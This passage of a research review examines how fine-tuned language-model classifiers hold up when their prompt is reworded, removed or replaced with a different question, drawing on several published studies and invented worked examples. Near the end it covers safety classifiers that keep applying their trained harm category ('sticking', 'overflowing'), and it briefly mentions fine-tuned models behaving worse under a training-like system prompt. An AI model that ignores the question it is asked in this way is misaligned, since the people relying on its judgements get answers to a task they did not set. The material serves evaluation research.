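| Mean, trained with detailed instruction | 0.502 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
| Sensitivity, baseline | 0.0905 | 0.0332 | 0.0126 |
| Sensitivity, short instruction | 0.0265 | 0.0143 | 0.0086 |
| Sensitivity, detailed instruction | 0.0299 | 0.0152 | 0.0189 |

At the two smaller sizes, fine-tuning with a single instruction made the models better and less sensitive to wording. Sensitivity fell by 71% and 67% at 1.7B and by 57% and 54% at 4B, and all four 95% intervals for Δ*S* lie below zero. At 1.7B, the improvement came largely from the worst instructions. The baseline scored only 0.200 with "Does the passage answer the query?" followed by the two allowed answers, and training with the short instruction raised this to 0.480. The score for the baseline's best instruction rose from 0.475 to 0.542. Fine-tuning plausibly supplied information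 about the task that some wordings had failed to convey to such a small model.

The effect is less clear at 8B. Sensitivity fell by 31% after training with the short instruction and rose by 50% after training with the detailed one, but both intervals include zero (−0.0151 to +0.0032 and −0.0073 to +0.0166). The baseline was already quite stable, so training had less room to improve it.

The difference between the two training instructions is better established. Choi subtracts one Δ*S* from the other, which gives 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. This difference can be reliable even when neither change is, because both are measured from the same baseline sensitivity, so the baseline's uncertainty cancels out. The difference was positive in all three training runs. A third training instruction, of intermediate detail, differed from the short one by nearly the same amount, 0.0106.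 At 1.7B and 4B, the two main instructions didn't differ reliably.

Choi doesn't claim to know why the detailed instruction leaves an 8B model more sensitive, since the short and detailed instructions differ in both length and the strictness of their criterion. The detailed instruction may be a more distant paraphrase of the test instructions than the short one is. The two test instructions that the paper prints in full both ask whether the passage "answers the query", and neither mentions substance or passages on the same topic. But that distance wouldn't explain why the smaller models show no such contrast. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) also compares training prompts, using 21 equivalent ones for the same task, but it tests each resulting model on that task only with the prompt used to train it, so it doesn't show which prompt leaves a model most robust to rewording.

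Choi checked the contrast on two models from other developers:

| | Baseline sensitivity | After short instruction | After detailed instruction | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 0.0024 (−0.0013 to 0.0086) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 | −0.0009 (−0.0044 to 0.0027) |

Gemma shows a contrast in the same direction as Qwen3-8B in all three runs, but its interval includes zero. Mistral shows no such contrast, and its sensitivity hardly changed. So the 8B result does not hold for all models of that size, and the large reductions at 1.7B and 4B come from a single model family.

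Users of the classifier may care more about whether fine-tuning still helps when the wording changes. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the baseline in 58 of 60 comparisons, which covered three model sizes, two training instructions and ten test instructions. In both exceptions, an 8B model trained with the detailed instruction scored slightly below the baseline (0.690 against 0.702 with one test instruction, and 0.715 against 0.721 with another). Choi doesn't give ranking scores under the training instructions themselves, so readers can't calculate how far scores drop or how much of the gain remains when the instruction is reworded.

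nDCG@10 can also miss a problem that accuracy would reveal. Suppose three passages have *s* scores of 3, 1 and −2, and the classifier labels everything above zero "Relevant". If a new instruction lowers every score by 1.5, they become 1.5, −0.5 and −3.5. The order is the same and so is nDCG@10, but the second passage is now "Irrelevant". A rewording that makes a model stricter or more lenient across the board could leave these results untouched and still lower its accuracy.

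### Product search, scored two ways

Choi does report accuracy for the other experiment, in which the model classifies products as relevant or irrelevant to English search queries from Amazon. Only exact matches count as relevant, so substitutes and accessories are irrelevant. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples, half of them relevant, using one of two instructions, E1 or E10. Choi then tested it on ten instructions, including those two, with both free generation and forced choice.

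In free generation, the model wrote up to six tokens and a program checked whether they began with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". The average accuracies were nearly the same under both methods, starting at about 65.5% and rising to between 67.0 and 67.4% after fine-tuning. The sensitivities, here in percentage points of accuracy, moved differently:

| | Baseline | Trained with E1 | Trained with E10 |
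|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to wording when measured by free generation, but slightly less sensitive or practically unchanged when measured by forced choice. Unreadable answers can't explain the disagreement, because the average valid-answer rate was 99.83%. Choi concludes that sensitivity depends partly on the scoring procedure, and that one shouldn't treat values from different procedures as interchangeable.

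Choi doesn't identify the mechanism, but the two methods could give different labels for borderline items when a label is split into several tokens. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Irrelevant" into "Ir" and "relevant". After some query, "Relevant" has a probability of 0.49 and "Ir" has 0.51, with "relevant" following "Ir" 95% of the time. Free generation picks the more likely first token, "Ir", and ends up with "Irrelevant". Forced choice compares the probabilities of the whole labels, 0.49 for "Relevant" and 0.51 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48 for "Irrelevant", and picks "Relevant".

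The differences are also very small. The baseline accuracies are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests about 600 test items, so a 0.2-point change in sensitivity is roughly one item. Choi gives confidence intervals for the ranking results but not for these differences.

Including the training instructions in the test affects the comparison too. A fine-tuned model that does especially well with its own training instruction has a larger spread for that reason alone. Leaving that instruction out, and calculating the standard deviation of the other nine published accuracies, gives this:

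| | Baseline, other nine | Fine-tuned, other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with E1, free generation | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Trained with E1, forced choice | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| Trained with E10, free generation | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| Trained with E10, forced choice | 1.33 | 1.09 |

The fine-tuned figures are slightly too low because the published accuracies are averages over three runs. For the model trained with E1, sensitivity to unseen wordings now falls under both scoring methods, though the methods still give conflicting results for E10. So part of the apparent increase under free generation came from an advantage for the training instruction.

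The published accuracies also make it possible to calculate the retained gain:

| | E1, free generation | E1, forced choice | E10, free generation | E10, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the training instruction, points | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Average gain with the other nine, points | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Retained gain | 21% | 30% | 39% | 60% |

This result is less reassuring than that of the ranking experiment. Changing the instruction lowers accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points, but fine-tuning had raised it by only 3 to 5. On average, a new wording removed between two fifths and four fifths of that gain. These fractions are rough because the gains are small and one point is about six items. Under forced choice, the baseline also scored lower with E1 (64.5%) than with the other nine instructions on average (65.6%), which left more room for improvement with E1.

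A model can improve more with a new wording than with the one used in training, but it can also get worse. Under forced choice, the model trained with instruction E10 gained 2.7 points when tested with E10 and 4.1 with E1, but lost 0.6 with E2.

### Small models that kept their accuracy

Raja and Vats report that fine-tuning eliminated the effect of prompt style. After training with the standard film-review prompt, their GPT-2 models stayed highly accurate with that prompt, the question-and-answer version and the good/bad version. The untuned models, given four labelled examples in the prompt, were about equally accurate with the first two versions and much less accurate with the good/bad version.

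The paper concludes that fine-tuning helps models learn the meaning of the task "beyond surface form". That may be true, but the test was easier on the fine-tuned models than it looks. According to the paper's formula, their prediction is whichever class gets the highest score, as with a classification head, so they don't write a label and can't give an unreadable answer. They also see no worked examples, so the words "good" and "bad" don't appear in their prompt. In the appendix examples, the good/bad prompt differs from the standard one by a single word after the film review, where "Sentiment:" becomes "Label:". The untuned models had to copy new label words from the worked examples and write an answer that a program could read.

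The question-and-answer version is a somewhat harder test because it moves the question in front of the review and puts quotation marks around it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results, and with only 200 test reviews, a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

### Tweets and the wrong chat markers

The tweet classifier of Yin and colleagues had much larger drops. They took their five best checkpoints and replaced the training template at test time:

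| Checkpoint | Training template | Other template | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, full fine-tuning, 0.315 epochs | 61.3% | 52.4% | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, LoRA, 1 epoch | 59.3% | 28.0% | 31.3 |
| Llama 2 base, full fine-tuning, 0.265 epochs | 58.5% | 42.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 base, full fine-tuning, 0.15 epochs | 58.4% | 43.8% | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 base, full fine-tuning, 0.135 epochs | 58.1% | 34.5% | 23.6 |

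Both templates give nearly the same instructions and ask for the three answers in JSON. Unlike the training template, the other one doesn't open with a plain "Instruction" heading, and it adds Llama 2's chat markers and a short system message. This is hardly a rewording, since the changes are to the text around the instruction.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the structure of its training prompts. Each tweet also appeared in training with separate prompts for its usefulness, the type of event and the type of aid. All four prompts had the same heading and general layout, so the model practised on different questions but never on a different layout. Among the four full fine-tunings of the base model, the longest-trained checkpoint lost the least accuracy and the shortest-trained lost the most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if overfitting to the layout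 simply grew with training. With only four checkpoints, this is weak evidence against the simplest version of their explanation.

The only checkpoint built on the chat model had the largest drop. In that model's earlier training, those markers came before ordinary conversational replies, so restoring them may have brought back some of the older behaviour. But this checkpoint is also the only one of the five that uses LoRA, so either difference, or neither, could explain the drop.

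At least part of the loss occurs because the model doesn't write its answer in the required form. With the training template, the example output is a single record containing all three labels, but with the other template it is a series of fragments, one of which has the name of an aid category followed by "False". The scoring program searches for three named fields, and the testers let the model try again up to five times if any was missing. If a field was still missing after that, they counted the tweet as wrong, even if the model had identified the disaster correctly.

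Requiring all three labels to be right makes the drop look even bigger. If a model got each label right 85% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right on 61% of tweets. At 75% per label, that would fall to 42%, so a 10-point drop on each label would appear as a 19-point drop overall. Yin and colleagues don't say how much of the drop comes from unreadable answers and how much from wrong ones.

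### Why do the results disagree?

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so what follows is inference from how the studies differ.

| Task | What changed in the prompt | Form of the answer | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage ranking | Wording of the instruction | One of two label words | Relevant passages near the top | Above baseline in 58 of 60 comparisons |
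| Product search | Wording of the instruction | One of two label words | Correct label | Average drop of 2 to 3 points |
| Film reviews | Final cue, position of the question | Highest-scoring class | Correct class | Accuracy "remains high" |
| Disaster tweets | Chat markers, heading, system message | JSON record with three labels | All three readable and correct | Drop of 9 to 31 points |

The studies changed different parts of the prompt. Choi reworded the instruction but kept each model's own chat template, while Yin and colleagues changed the template and left the instruction almost unchanged. A classifier could easily tolerate one change and not the other, so the results don't really contradict each other. For the same reason, it is risky to call a classifier "robust to prompt changes" after testing only paraphrases, or "fragile" after testing only new template markers.

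The answer format probably matters just as much. A JSON record with three fields gives the model many more chances to go wrong than a single word does, and forced choice or a classification head removes such format failures. Tests on untuned models provide some independent support. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of tiny format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the written answer had to begin with the right label, but only 11% did when they took the most probable allowed answer. In Choi's product-search test, by contrast, switching between free generation and forced choice changed average accuracy very little, because almost every answer was readable and there were hardly any format failures to remove.

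Differences between the models probably explain less. Choi's models were newer than Llama 2 and had all received instruction training, which could have made them more tolerant of rewording, as the comparison by Qin and colleagues would suggest. But the GPT-2 models kept their accuracy despite being older and much weaker than Llama 2, so not every design requires a capable starting model. One may be required when the classifier has to write its answer.

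If this is right, much of the loss on the tweets should disappear when the same checkpoints choose from fixed lists of event types and aid types instead of writing JSON. Any remaining loss would better estimate how much the chat markers had damaged the classification itself. Rewording the instructions while keeping the original heading and layout would then show whether the tweet classifier is sensitive to wording. Yin and colleagues' test could not show this because its instructions were nearly identical.

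## Does accuracy hold when the prompt is removed?

Removing parts of the training prompt has lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned models by anywhere from less than 1 point to about 28. Those figures come from mathematics questions, and there is little direct evidence about text classifiers.

Two studies of text classifiers left the prompt out of both training and testing, which tests whether a classifier needs a prompt at all. A film-review classifier trained and tested on bare reviews, for example, is in the matched condition because the format doesn't change. In the prompt-free condition, the classifier is trained with a question around each review and then tested on bare reviews. Only this condition shows whether what the model learned depends on the prompt.

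### Training and testing without a prompt

*Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (Logan, Balažević and colleagues, 2021) calls an input with no instruction or examples a null prompt. The models in the paper, RoBERTa and ALBERT, fill in a blank instead of continuing a text. An ordinary prompt might add "It was" and a blank after a film review, and the model fills the blank with a label word such as "great" or "terrible". A null prompt has only the review and the blank, but the model still chooses between the same label words.

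They fine-tuned each model on 16 examples per class, used 16 more per class to decide when to stop, and repeated this with ten random samples of examples. The scores are accuracy or F1, depending on the dataset:

| Dataset | RoBERTa, written prompt | RoBERTa, null prompt | ALBERT, written prompt | ALBERT, null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 63.9 | 59.9 | 73.5 | 53.7 |
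| CB (inference) | 90.6 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.4 |
| MNLI (inference) | 66.5 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 58.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 74.1 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 57.4 | 65.8 | 73.9 | 67.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 62.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 68.8 | 54.6 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.6 | 83.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Logan and colleagues call null prompts competitive. That seems fair for RoBERTa, which did better without a written prompt on four of the eight datasets and lost about 2 points on average. ALBERT did better on only two and lost about 4 points on average, with a 20-point drop on BoolQ. When the researchers removed the prompt and also replaced the label words with random tokens, the classifiers still significantly outperformed a standard classification head on three datasets for RoBERTa and five for ALBERT.

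*Do Prompts Solve NLP Tasks Using Natural Language?* (2022) tested RoBERTa on eight sentence-classification datasets with null prompts, sentence-like templates ("It was"), and short headings ("Sentiment:"), which it calls schema prompts. With few training examples, schema prompts beat null prompts on seven datasets, by 0.5 to 4.6 points, while templates and null prompts each did better on four. With the full training sets, schema and null prompts also each did better on four, and the paper concludes that plenty of data overrides the benefit of a hint about the task. This holds on average, but schema prompts' lead over null prompts grew on two datasets, from 1.7 to 4.3 points on customer reviews and from 1.2 to 3.5 on film reviews with five grades.

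The two studies differ on one result. On SST-2, RoBERTa scored 92.6 with a written prompt in both, but with a null prompt it scored 83.8 in one and 92.7 in the other. The position of the blank may partly explain the difference, since Logan and colleagues chose it arbitrarily and found that it can matter a lot.

A model can often learn a classification task nearly as well without an instruction as with one, so if a classifier trained with a prompt fails without it, the likely cause is how it was trained rather than the task itself.

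### The baseline without a prompt

The prompt-free column also needs a score for the untuned model. Forced choice usually uses only the next word, which may be uninformative even when a word soon after it would reveal the model's answer. *Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about an accepted paper, in which LLaMA2-13B continues "It is" with "a very good paper". The sentiment becomes clear only at the third word, "good".

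To use such later words, one could add up all the ways of reaching label word *c* after *i* intermediate tokens:

P(*c* after *i* tokens | *x*) = Σ P(*w* | *x*) · P(*c* | *x*, *w*),

where *x* is the input and the sum runs over every possible sequence *w* of *i* tokens. There are far too many sequences to compute this directly. Qian and colleagues approximate it by putting *i* meaningless placeholder tokens after the input and reading off the model's prediction at that point. A single run of the model gives the predictions for all positions.

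They tested two sizes of LLaMA2 without task-specific fine-tuning, comparing the average accuracy over more than 30 written prompts per dataset with the accuracy on the bare text:

| Dataset | 13B, written prompts | 13B, no prompt | 70B, written prompts | 70B, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 82.3 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| AGnews (news topics) | 80.5 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
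| Yahoo (question topics) | 50.5 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 48.0 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 81.6 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.1 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 65.3 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 64.5 | 63.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| ISEAR (emotions) | 41.6 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 42.7 |

For the 13B model, removing the prompt changed accuracy by less than 1 point on every dataset. The 70B model lost 2.8 points on Yahoo and 6 on SST-2, but its accuracy changed little on the other datasets. Both columns use the placeholder method, so the table doesn't show how an untuned model does without a prompt under ordinary next-token scoring. Even with written prompts, next-token scoring averaged only 56.5% for the 13B model and 53.3% for the 70B model, compared with 68.7% and 67.5% for the placeholder method.

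A tester who scores only the next token may underestimate the baseline in the prompt-free condition and so overestimate the retained gain. Better scoring can't fix every case. An untuned model that sees only a film review and has to choose between "yes" and "no" can hardly do better than guess, because those words, unlike "good" and "bad", don't indicate what it should judge.

Removing only part of a prompt does less harm to an untuned model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) searched prompts with worked examples for text that could be deleted without changing the propositions in the output, and found that it could delete 65.3% of the characters on average. The average was 86% and 79% for the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, 52% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 44% for a 24-billion-parameter model. Because the search kept only harmless deletions, these figures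 measure how much of a prompt is redundant. Deleting the same amount at random could do much more damage.

### Training with a prompt and testing without it

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, wanted to know how prompt templates affect a model's safety after fine-tuning, but they also measured its accuracy with many pairs of training and test templates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three random seeds for each template. Four of the pairs come close to removing something from the training prompt. Accuracies are in percent, and the retained gains are calculated from them:

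| Removed at test time | Baseline, before | Baseline, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety message | 6.5 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 42% |
| Chat markers around the Alpaca template | 20.6 | 9.1 | 33.1 | 32.5 | 188% |
| Chat markers around a plain question | 20.3 | 15.3 | 33.4 | 25.1 | 75% |
| Alpaca template | 9.1 | 15.3 | 34.0 | 6.1 | −37% |

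The Alpaca template is a widely used layout with an opening sentence about completing a request and headings for the instruction and the response. All of these tests kept some prompt text with the problem. In the last two rows, the test prompt still had the words "Question:" and "Answer:", so the last row is partly a swap of one prompt format for another.

Removing the safety message lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only 2 points, but its advantage over the untuned model shrank by more than half, because the untuned model did very badly with the message and much better without it. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning came from undoing the harm the message caused, which no longer helps once the message is gone. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.0%, while the baseline's rose from 69.5% to 71.1%, eliminating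 the 3.6-point gain.

Multiple-choice questions are closer to classification. Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on OpenOrca, a collection of questions with worked answers, and tested it on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Without the safety message, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, but the baseline's rose from 34.6% to 56.6%. The fine-tuned model's lead therefore shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 1.8, about 10% of its original size. The fine-tuned model's scores alone would suggest that removing the message had helped. These results come from a single run.

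Removing the chat markers lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when the Alpaca headings stayed and by 8.3 points when only a plain question was left. Either the markers or the headings alone may have been enough to bring out the trained behaviour. Mistral-7B-Instruct fits this pattern, since it gained 1.7 points when the headings stayed and lost 22.8 with only the question. But the untuned Mistral also lost 15.4 points with only the question, so about two thirds of that drop was not due to fine-tuning.

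The largest drop came when Llama was trained with the Alpaca template and tested without it. It scored 6.1%, below the untuned model's 15.3%. A model trained with the plain "Question:" and "Answer:" layout and tested with the Alpaca template lost only 6 points. Mistral's losses were similarly uneven, at 24 points in one direction and 1 in the other. So the effect of adding text to a prompt is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. The study doesn't report how many of the failures were wrong sums and how many were answers the scoring program couldn't read.

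Removing a sentence from the prompt can also improve a classifier. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on this shortcut would do badly. In some training runs, they added a sentence describing the shortcut to the prompt and left it out at test time.

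When the test prompt didn't mention the shortcut, models trained with a sentence describing it were much more accurate than models trained without that sentence. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while a sentence about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, helped much less. When the test prompt did mention the shortcut, the model trained with the sentence was less accurate, which Wichers and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the shortcut. The model had apparently learned to use the shortcut mainly when the prompt described it. This is good evidence that a classifier's rule can depend on one sentence of its prompt, but the rest of the prompt stayed in place, so the results don't show whether accuracy holds when the whole prompt is removed.

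According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B gets a default system prompt, beginning "You are Qwen", whenever the fine-tuning data doesn't include one. A developer may therefore train with a system prompt without knowing it, and a test meant to have no prompt may still contain one if the testing software adds the same default.

Leftover fragments of the prompt may also affect results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model fine-tuned on risky advice behaved worse when the system prompt merely resembled the one from training, for example by mentioning "quarantine mode". The same words had no effect before that fine-tuning. This result concerns behaviour rather than classification accuracy, but it is a reason to print the exact input, including special tokens, before calling a test prompt-free.

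### When the item itself contains a prompt

The correct label for an assistant's reply, such as "Go ahead, nobody will notice," may depend on the user's message, so removing that message is different from removing an instruction.

Suppose a test has 1,000 replies, half of them unsafe. For 600, the reply alone settles the label. For the other 400, the label depends on the user's message, and half of these are unsafe. Without the messages, an ideal classifier would get the 600 right and about half of the 400, which makes 80%. In general, if a share *d* of the items depends on the missing text and those items are evenly split between two classes, the limit is 1 − *d*/2. Three invented classifiers might score as follows:

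| | With user's message | Reply only | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 79% | 16 |
| Classifier B | 94% | 92% | 2 |
| Classifier C | 79% | 79% | 0 |

Classifier A's accuracy drops the most when the user's message is removed, but it is the best of the three. It uses the message when available, and without it does about as well as anyone could judging harm from the reply alone. Classifier C probably ignores the message. Classifier B scores 12 points above that limit without the message, so the replies must contain clues that have little to do with whether they are harmful. Perhaps a different model wrote the unsafe replies, and that model writes longer ones. If so, B's accuracy may fall sharply on replies from another source.

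Researchers use the same reasoning to check datasets for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A hypothesis-only baseline learns from the hypotheses and labels without seeing the premises. If it clearly beats always choosing the most common label, the hypotheses contain clues to the label. Such clues can easily arise when people write the sentences to order, for example if people asked to write a contradiction often use "nobody" or "never". *Mind the instructions* (2023) cites two 2018 papers, by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues, as evidence that common datasets contain such misleading correlations. It also uses datasets designed to avoid these correlations, on which a classifier that relies on the clues should do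 worse.

Training a model on hypotheses alone shows whether the data contains clues to the label, and removing the premise from the input of a classifier trained on both sentences shows whether that classifier can use them. A low score in the second test doesn't prove that the data is free of such clues, because the classifier may just be handling an unfamiliar input badly, and a high score doesn't prove that it ignores the premise when it has one. Testers can check whether the classifier ignores the premise by giving it the same hypothesis with two premises that require different labels, or the same reply after two different user messages.

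Some templates contain both an instruction and information that the label depends on, such as Llama Guard's list of unsafe categories. If a tester removes the whole template, a message that is unsafe only under a particular list no longer has a definite correct label. A classifier that still gives the "right" answer for nearly all such messages is probably applying a list it learned in training, and it might keep using that list after a customer supplies a different one.

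## What should happen when the new prompt asks for a different task?

When a new prompt asks a different question, a classifier that follows the prompt should become less accurate on the old labels and more accurate on the new ones, so the tester needs correct labels for both questions.

### Scoring both sets of labels

Suppose a developer trains a classifier with the prompt "Is this review positive?" and a tester replaces it with "Is this review about food?" The 1,000 test reviews consist of 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows how many of each kind four invented classifiers answer "yes" to under the new prompt, and how they score on each set of labels:

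| Kind of review | Old label | New label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, restaurant | yes | yes | 240 | 235 | 230 | 250 |
| Negative, restaurant | no | yes | 235 | 20 | 20 | 250 |
| Positive, film | yes | no | 15 | 225 | 15 | 250 |
| Negative, film | no | no | 10 | 20 | 5 | 250 |
| Accuracy on old labels | | | 51% | 92% | 72% | 50% |
| Accuracy on new labels | | | 95% | 51% | 73% | 50% |

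If all four classifiers scored 92% with the training prompt, then A has dropped by 41 points on the old labels and B hasn't dropped at all, even though A is doing the task in the new prompt and B is still judging whether the review is positive. A also scores almost the same on the old labels as D, which answers "yes" to everything.

A still gets 51% on the old labels because the two sets of labels agree on half the reviews. Only the other 500 reviews can show which question a classifier is answering. Every "yes" or "no" there matches exactly one of the two labels, so the two accuracies on these reviews add up to 100%. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, use this property to find out which of two features a model relies on. One of their pairs, sentiment and whether the review is about a film or a restaurant,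 is almost the same as the pair in this example.

If the labels agree on a share *a* of the items, the share of conflicting items that the classifier answers according to the new prompt is

½ + (new accuracy − old accuracy) / [2(1 − *a*)].

This gives 94% for A, 9% for B, 51% for C and 50% for D. C and D have similar figures for different reasons, which are visible only in the separate rows. C outputs "yes" almost only for positive restaurant reviews, as if it had combined the two questions.

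The tester should include both restaurant and film reviews. If all the items were film reviews, the right answer to the food question would nearly always be "no", and a broken classifier that always said "no" would seem to follow the prompt. The tester should also give the new prompt to the untuned baseline model, in case that model can't tell restaurant reviews from film reviews either.

Even without fine-tuning, a model doesn't always follow an instruction over other signals in the prompt. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models 16 worked examples that fitted two rules equally well, then tested them on items where the rules conflicted. text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions, used the less standard rule 30.5% of the time on average across several datasets. An instruction to use that rule raised the figure only to 54.7%, and it didn't help the older davinci model at all.

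### Learning from misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked whether a prompt has to describe the task for a model to learn it. They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, the task with a premise and a hypothesis. The templates fall into five categories:

| Category | Example of the text added to the two sentences |
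|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that", then the hypothesis |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as", then the hypothesis |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None |

They trained most of the models on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, and gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt. The labels were always for the inference task, even when the template described a different one. Each model had the same template in training and testing, so the experiment tests the effect of a strange prompt but not of a change in prompt between training and testing.

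Models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, at every number of examples. The effects of misleading templates differed by model. T0 with 3 billion parameters, a model trained on many tasks with written instructions, did as well with moderately misleading templates as with instructive ones. It did significantly worse with extremely misleading templates when it had 8 to 128 examples. ALBERT did better with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones. Null templates were much worse overall, whereas Logan and colleagues found null prompts competitive, though some null templates nearly caught up on ALBERT after 32 examples.

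The label words mattered more than the template. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the hypothesis followed than when "no" meant that it followed. T0 also learned faster from a question about whether the paragraph starts with "the", with "yes" and "no" as labels, than from a proper inference question with "cat" and "dog" as labels.

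Without further training, T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% on the inference labels both when the prompt asked an inference question and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. Every sentence in the test was grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" each time and scored 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick concluded that their results contradict the common assumption that prompts work as meaningful task instructions, and that models were far from fully understanding them. They also rejected the explanation that the models ignored their prompts, because some categories of template consistently slowed learning.

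One can object that a learner with labelled examples is right to trust the labels over a misleading question. A later study from the same group, Webson, Loo and colleagues' *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), gives some support for this. In its small pilot with students, one participant had to say whether sentences were paraphrases but got feedback based on the inference labels, and soon worked out the real task.

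The main experiment had no such feedback. The researchers analysed responses from 504 online workers, each of whom saw a single test item before control questions. For the misleading prompts, they chose only sentence pairs for which the question asked and the inference question had opposite answers. The workers mostly answered the question they were asked. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to answer the inference question instead. GPT-4 behaved more like the workers, but not reliably. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, it gave the inference answer for all five pairs.

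The human results also corrected an assumption in the earlier paper, which described it as hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when the only "instruction" was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Given almost the same complaint, the workers scored 79%, though on sentence pairs the researchers had picked to be easy. Since people also fall back on the obvious task when the prompt gives them nothing to do, doing well with an irrelevant prompt isn't a sign of a defect, and ignoring a clear question is better evidence of one.

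### Sticking and overflowing

These models had either learned from a few examples or been trained on many tasks. A classifier may instead be trained on thousands of examples of a single task, which gives it more opportunity to learn an answer that doesn't depend on the prompt. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) reports an early sign of this in the language model mT5, which learned to answer inference questions with "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False", even though the prompt contained a worked trivia example.

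Martin and Roger found that a classifier can also keep answering the old question. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with LoRA on synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant. In one dataset, the label shows whether the user wants help with a cyber attack or similar harm, and the prompt lists what to block and what to allow, then asks for "1" or "0". They computed the training loss only on that answer token.

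The resulting classifiers performed just as well when the researchers paraphrased the prompt and when they replaced "0" and "1" with "no" and "yes". The fine-tuned model also scored the same item more consistently across the two answer formats than the untuned model did.

Two failures appeared when the question changed. Martin and Roger call the first "sticking". They gave a model trained on harm classification the same kind of conversations, but with the question "is the user French?" The model kept outputting "yes" for the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it would have answered correctly before fine-tuning. The second failure is "overflowing", in which the model applies a broader category than the prompt describes. A model trained to detect cyber harm began flagging chemical harms and misinformation, even though its prompt was only about cyber attacks.

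They measured both failures with the log-odds of the answer, log[P(yes)/P(no)]. A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a value of 2 means "yes" has a probability of about 88% if those are the only options. Log-odds can show that the old task still influences the model even when that influence is too weak to change the answer. Converting them into the accuracies in the table above would require knowing how many answers changed.

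The French question is also a limited test. Presumably few users in synthetic conversations about hacking give any sign of being French, so the correct answer would nearly always be "no". The test can then detect a model that wrongly says "yes" to harmful requests, but it can't show whether the model still recognises a French user. Testing that would require both harmful and harmless requests from both French and non-French users, just as the invented example needs all four kinds of review.

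Martin and Roger attribute this to the model inferring the rule from the training data instead of reading it from the prompt. When training uses only one question, "say yes to cyber harm" gives the same labels as following the prompt. So does "say yes to any harm", if the examples labelled "0" are all innocent requests. The allowed requests in the cyber dataset were educational, defensive or authorised, so the model probably never saw a request for a chemical weapon labelled "0". Rewording the training prompt wouldn't obviously fix this, because the correct label would still never depend on what the prompt asked.

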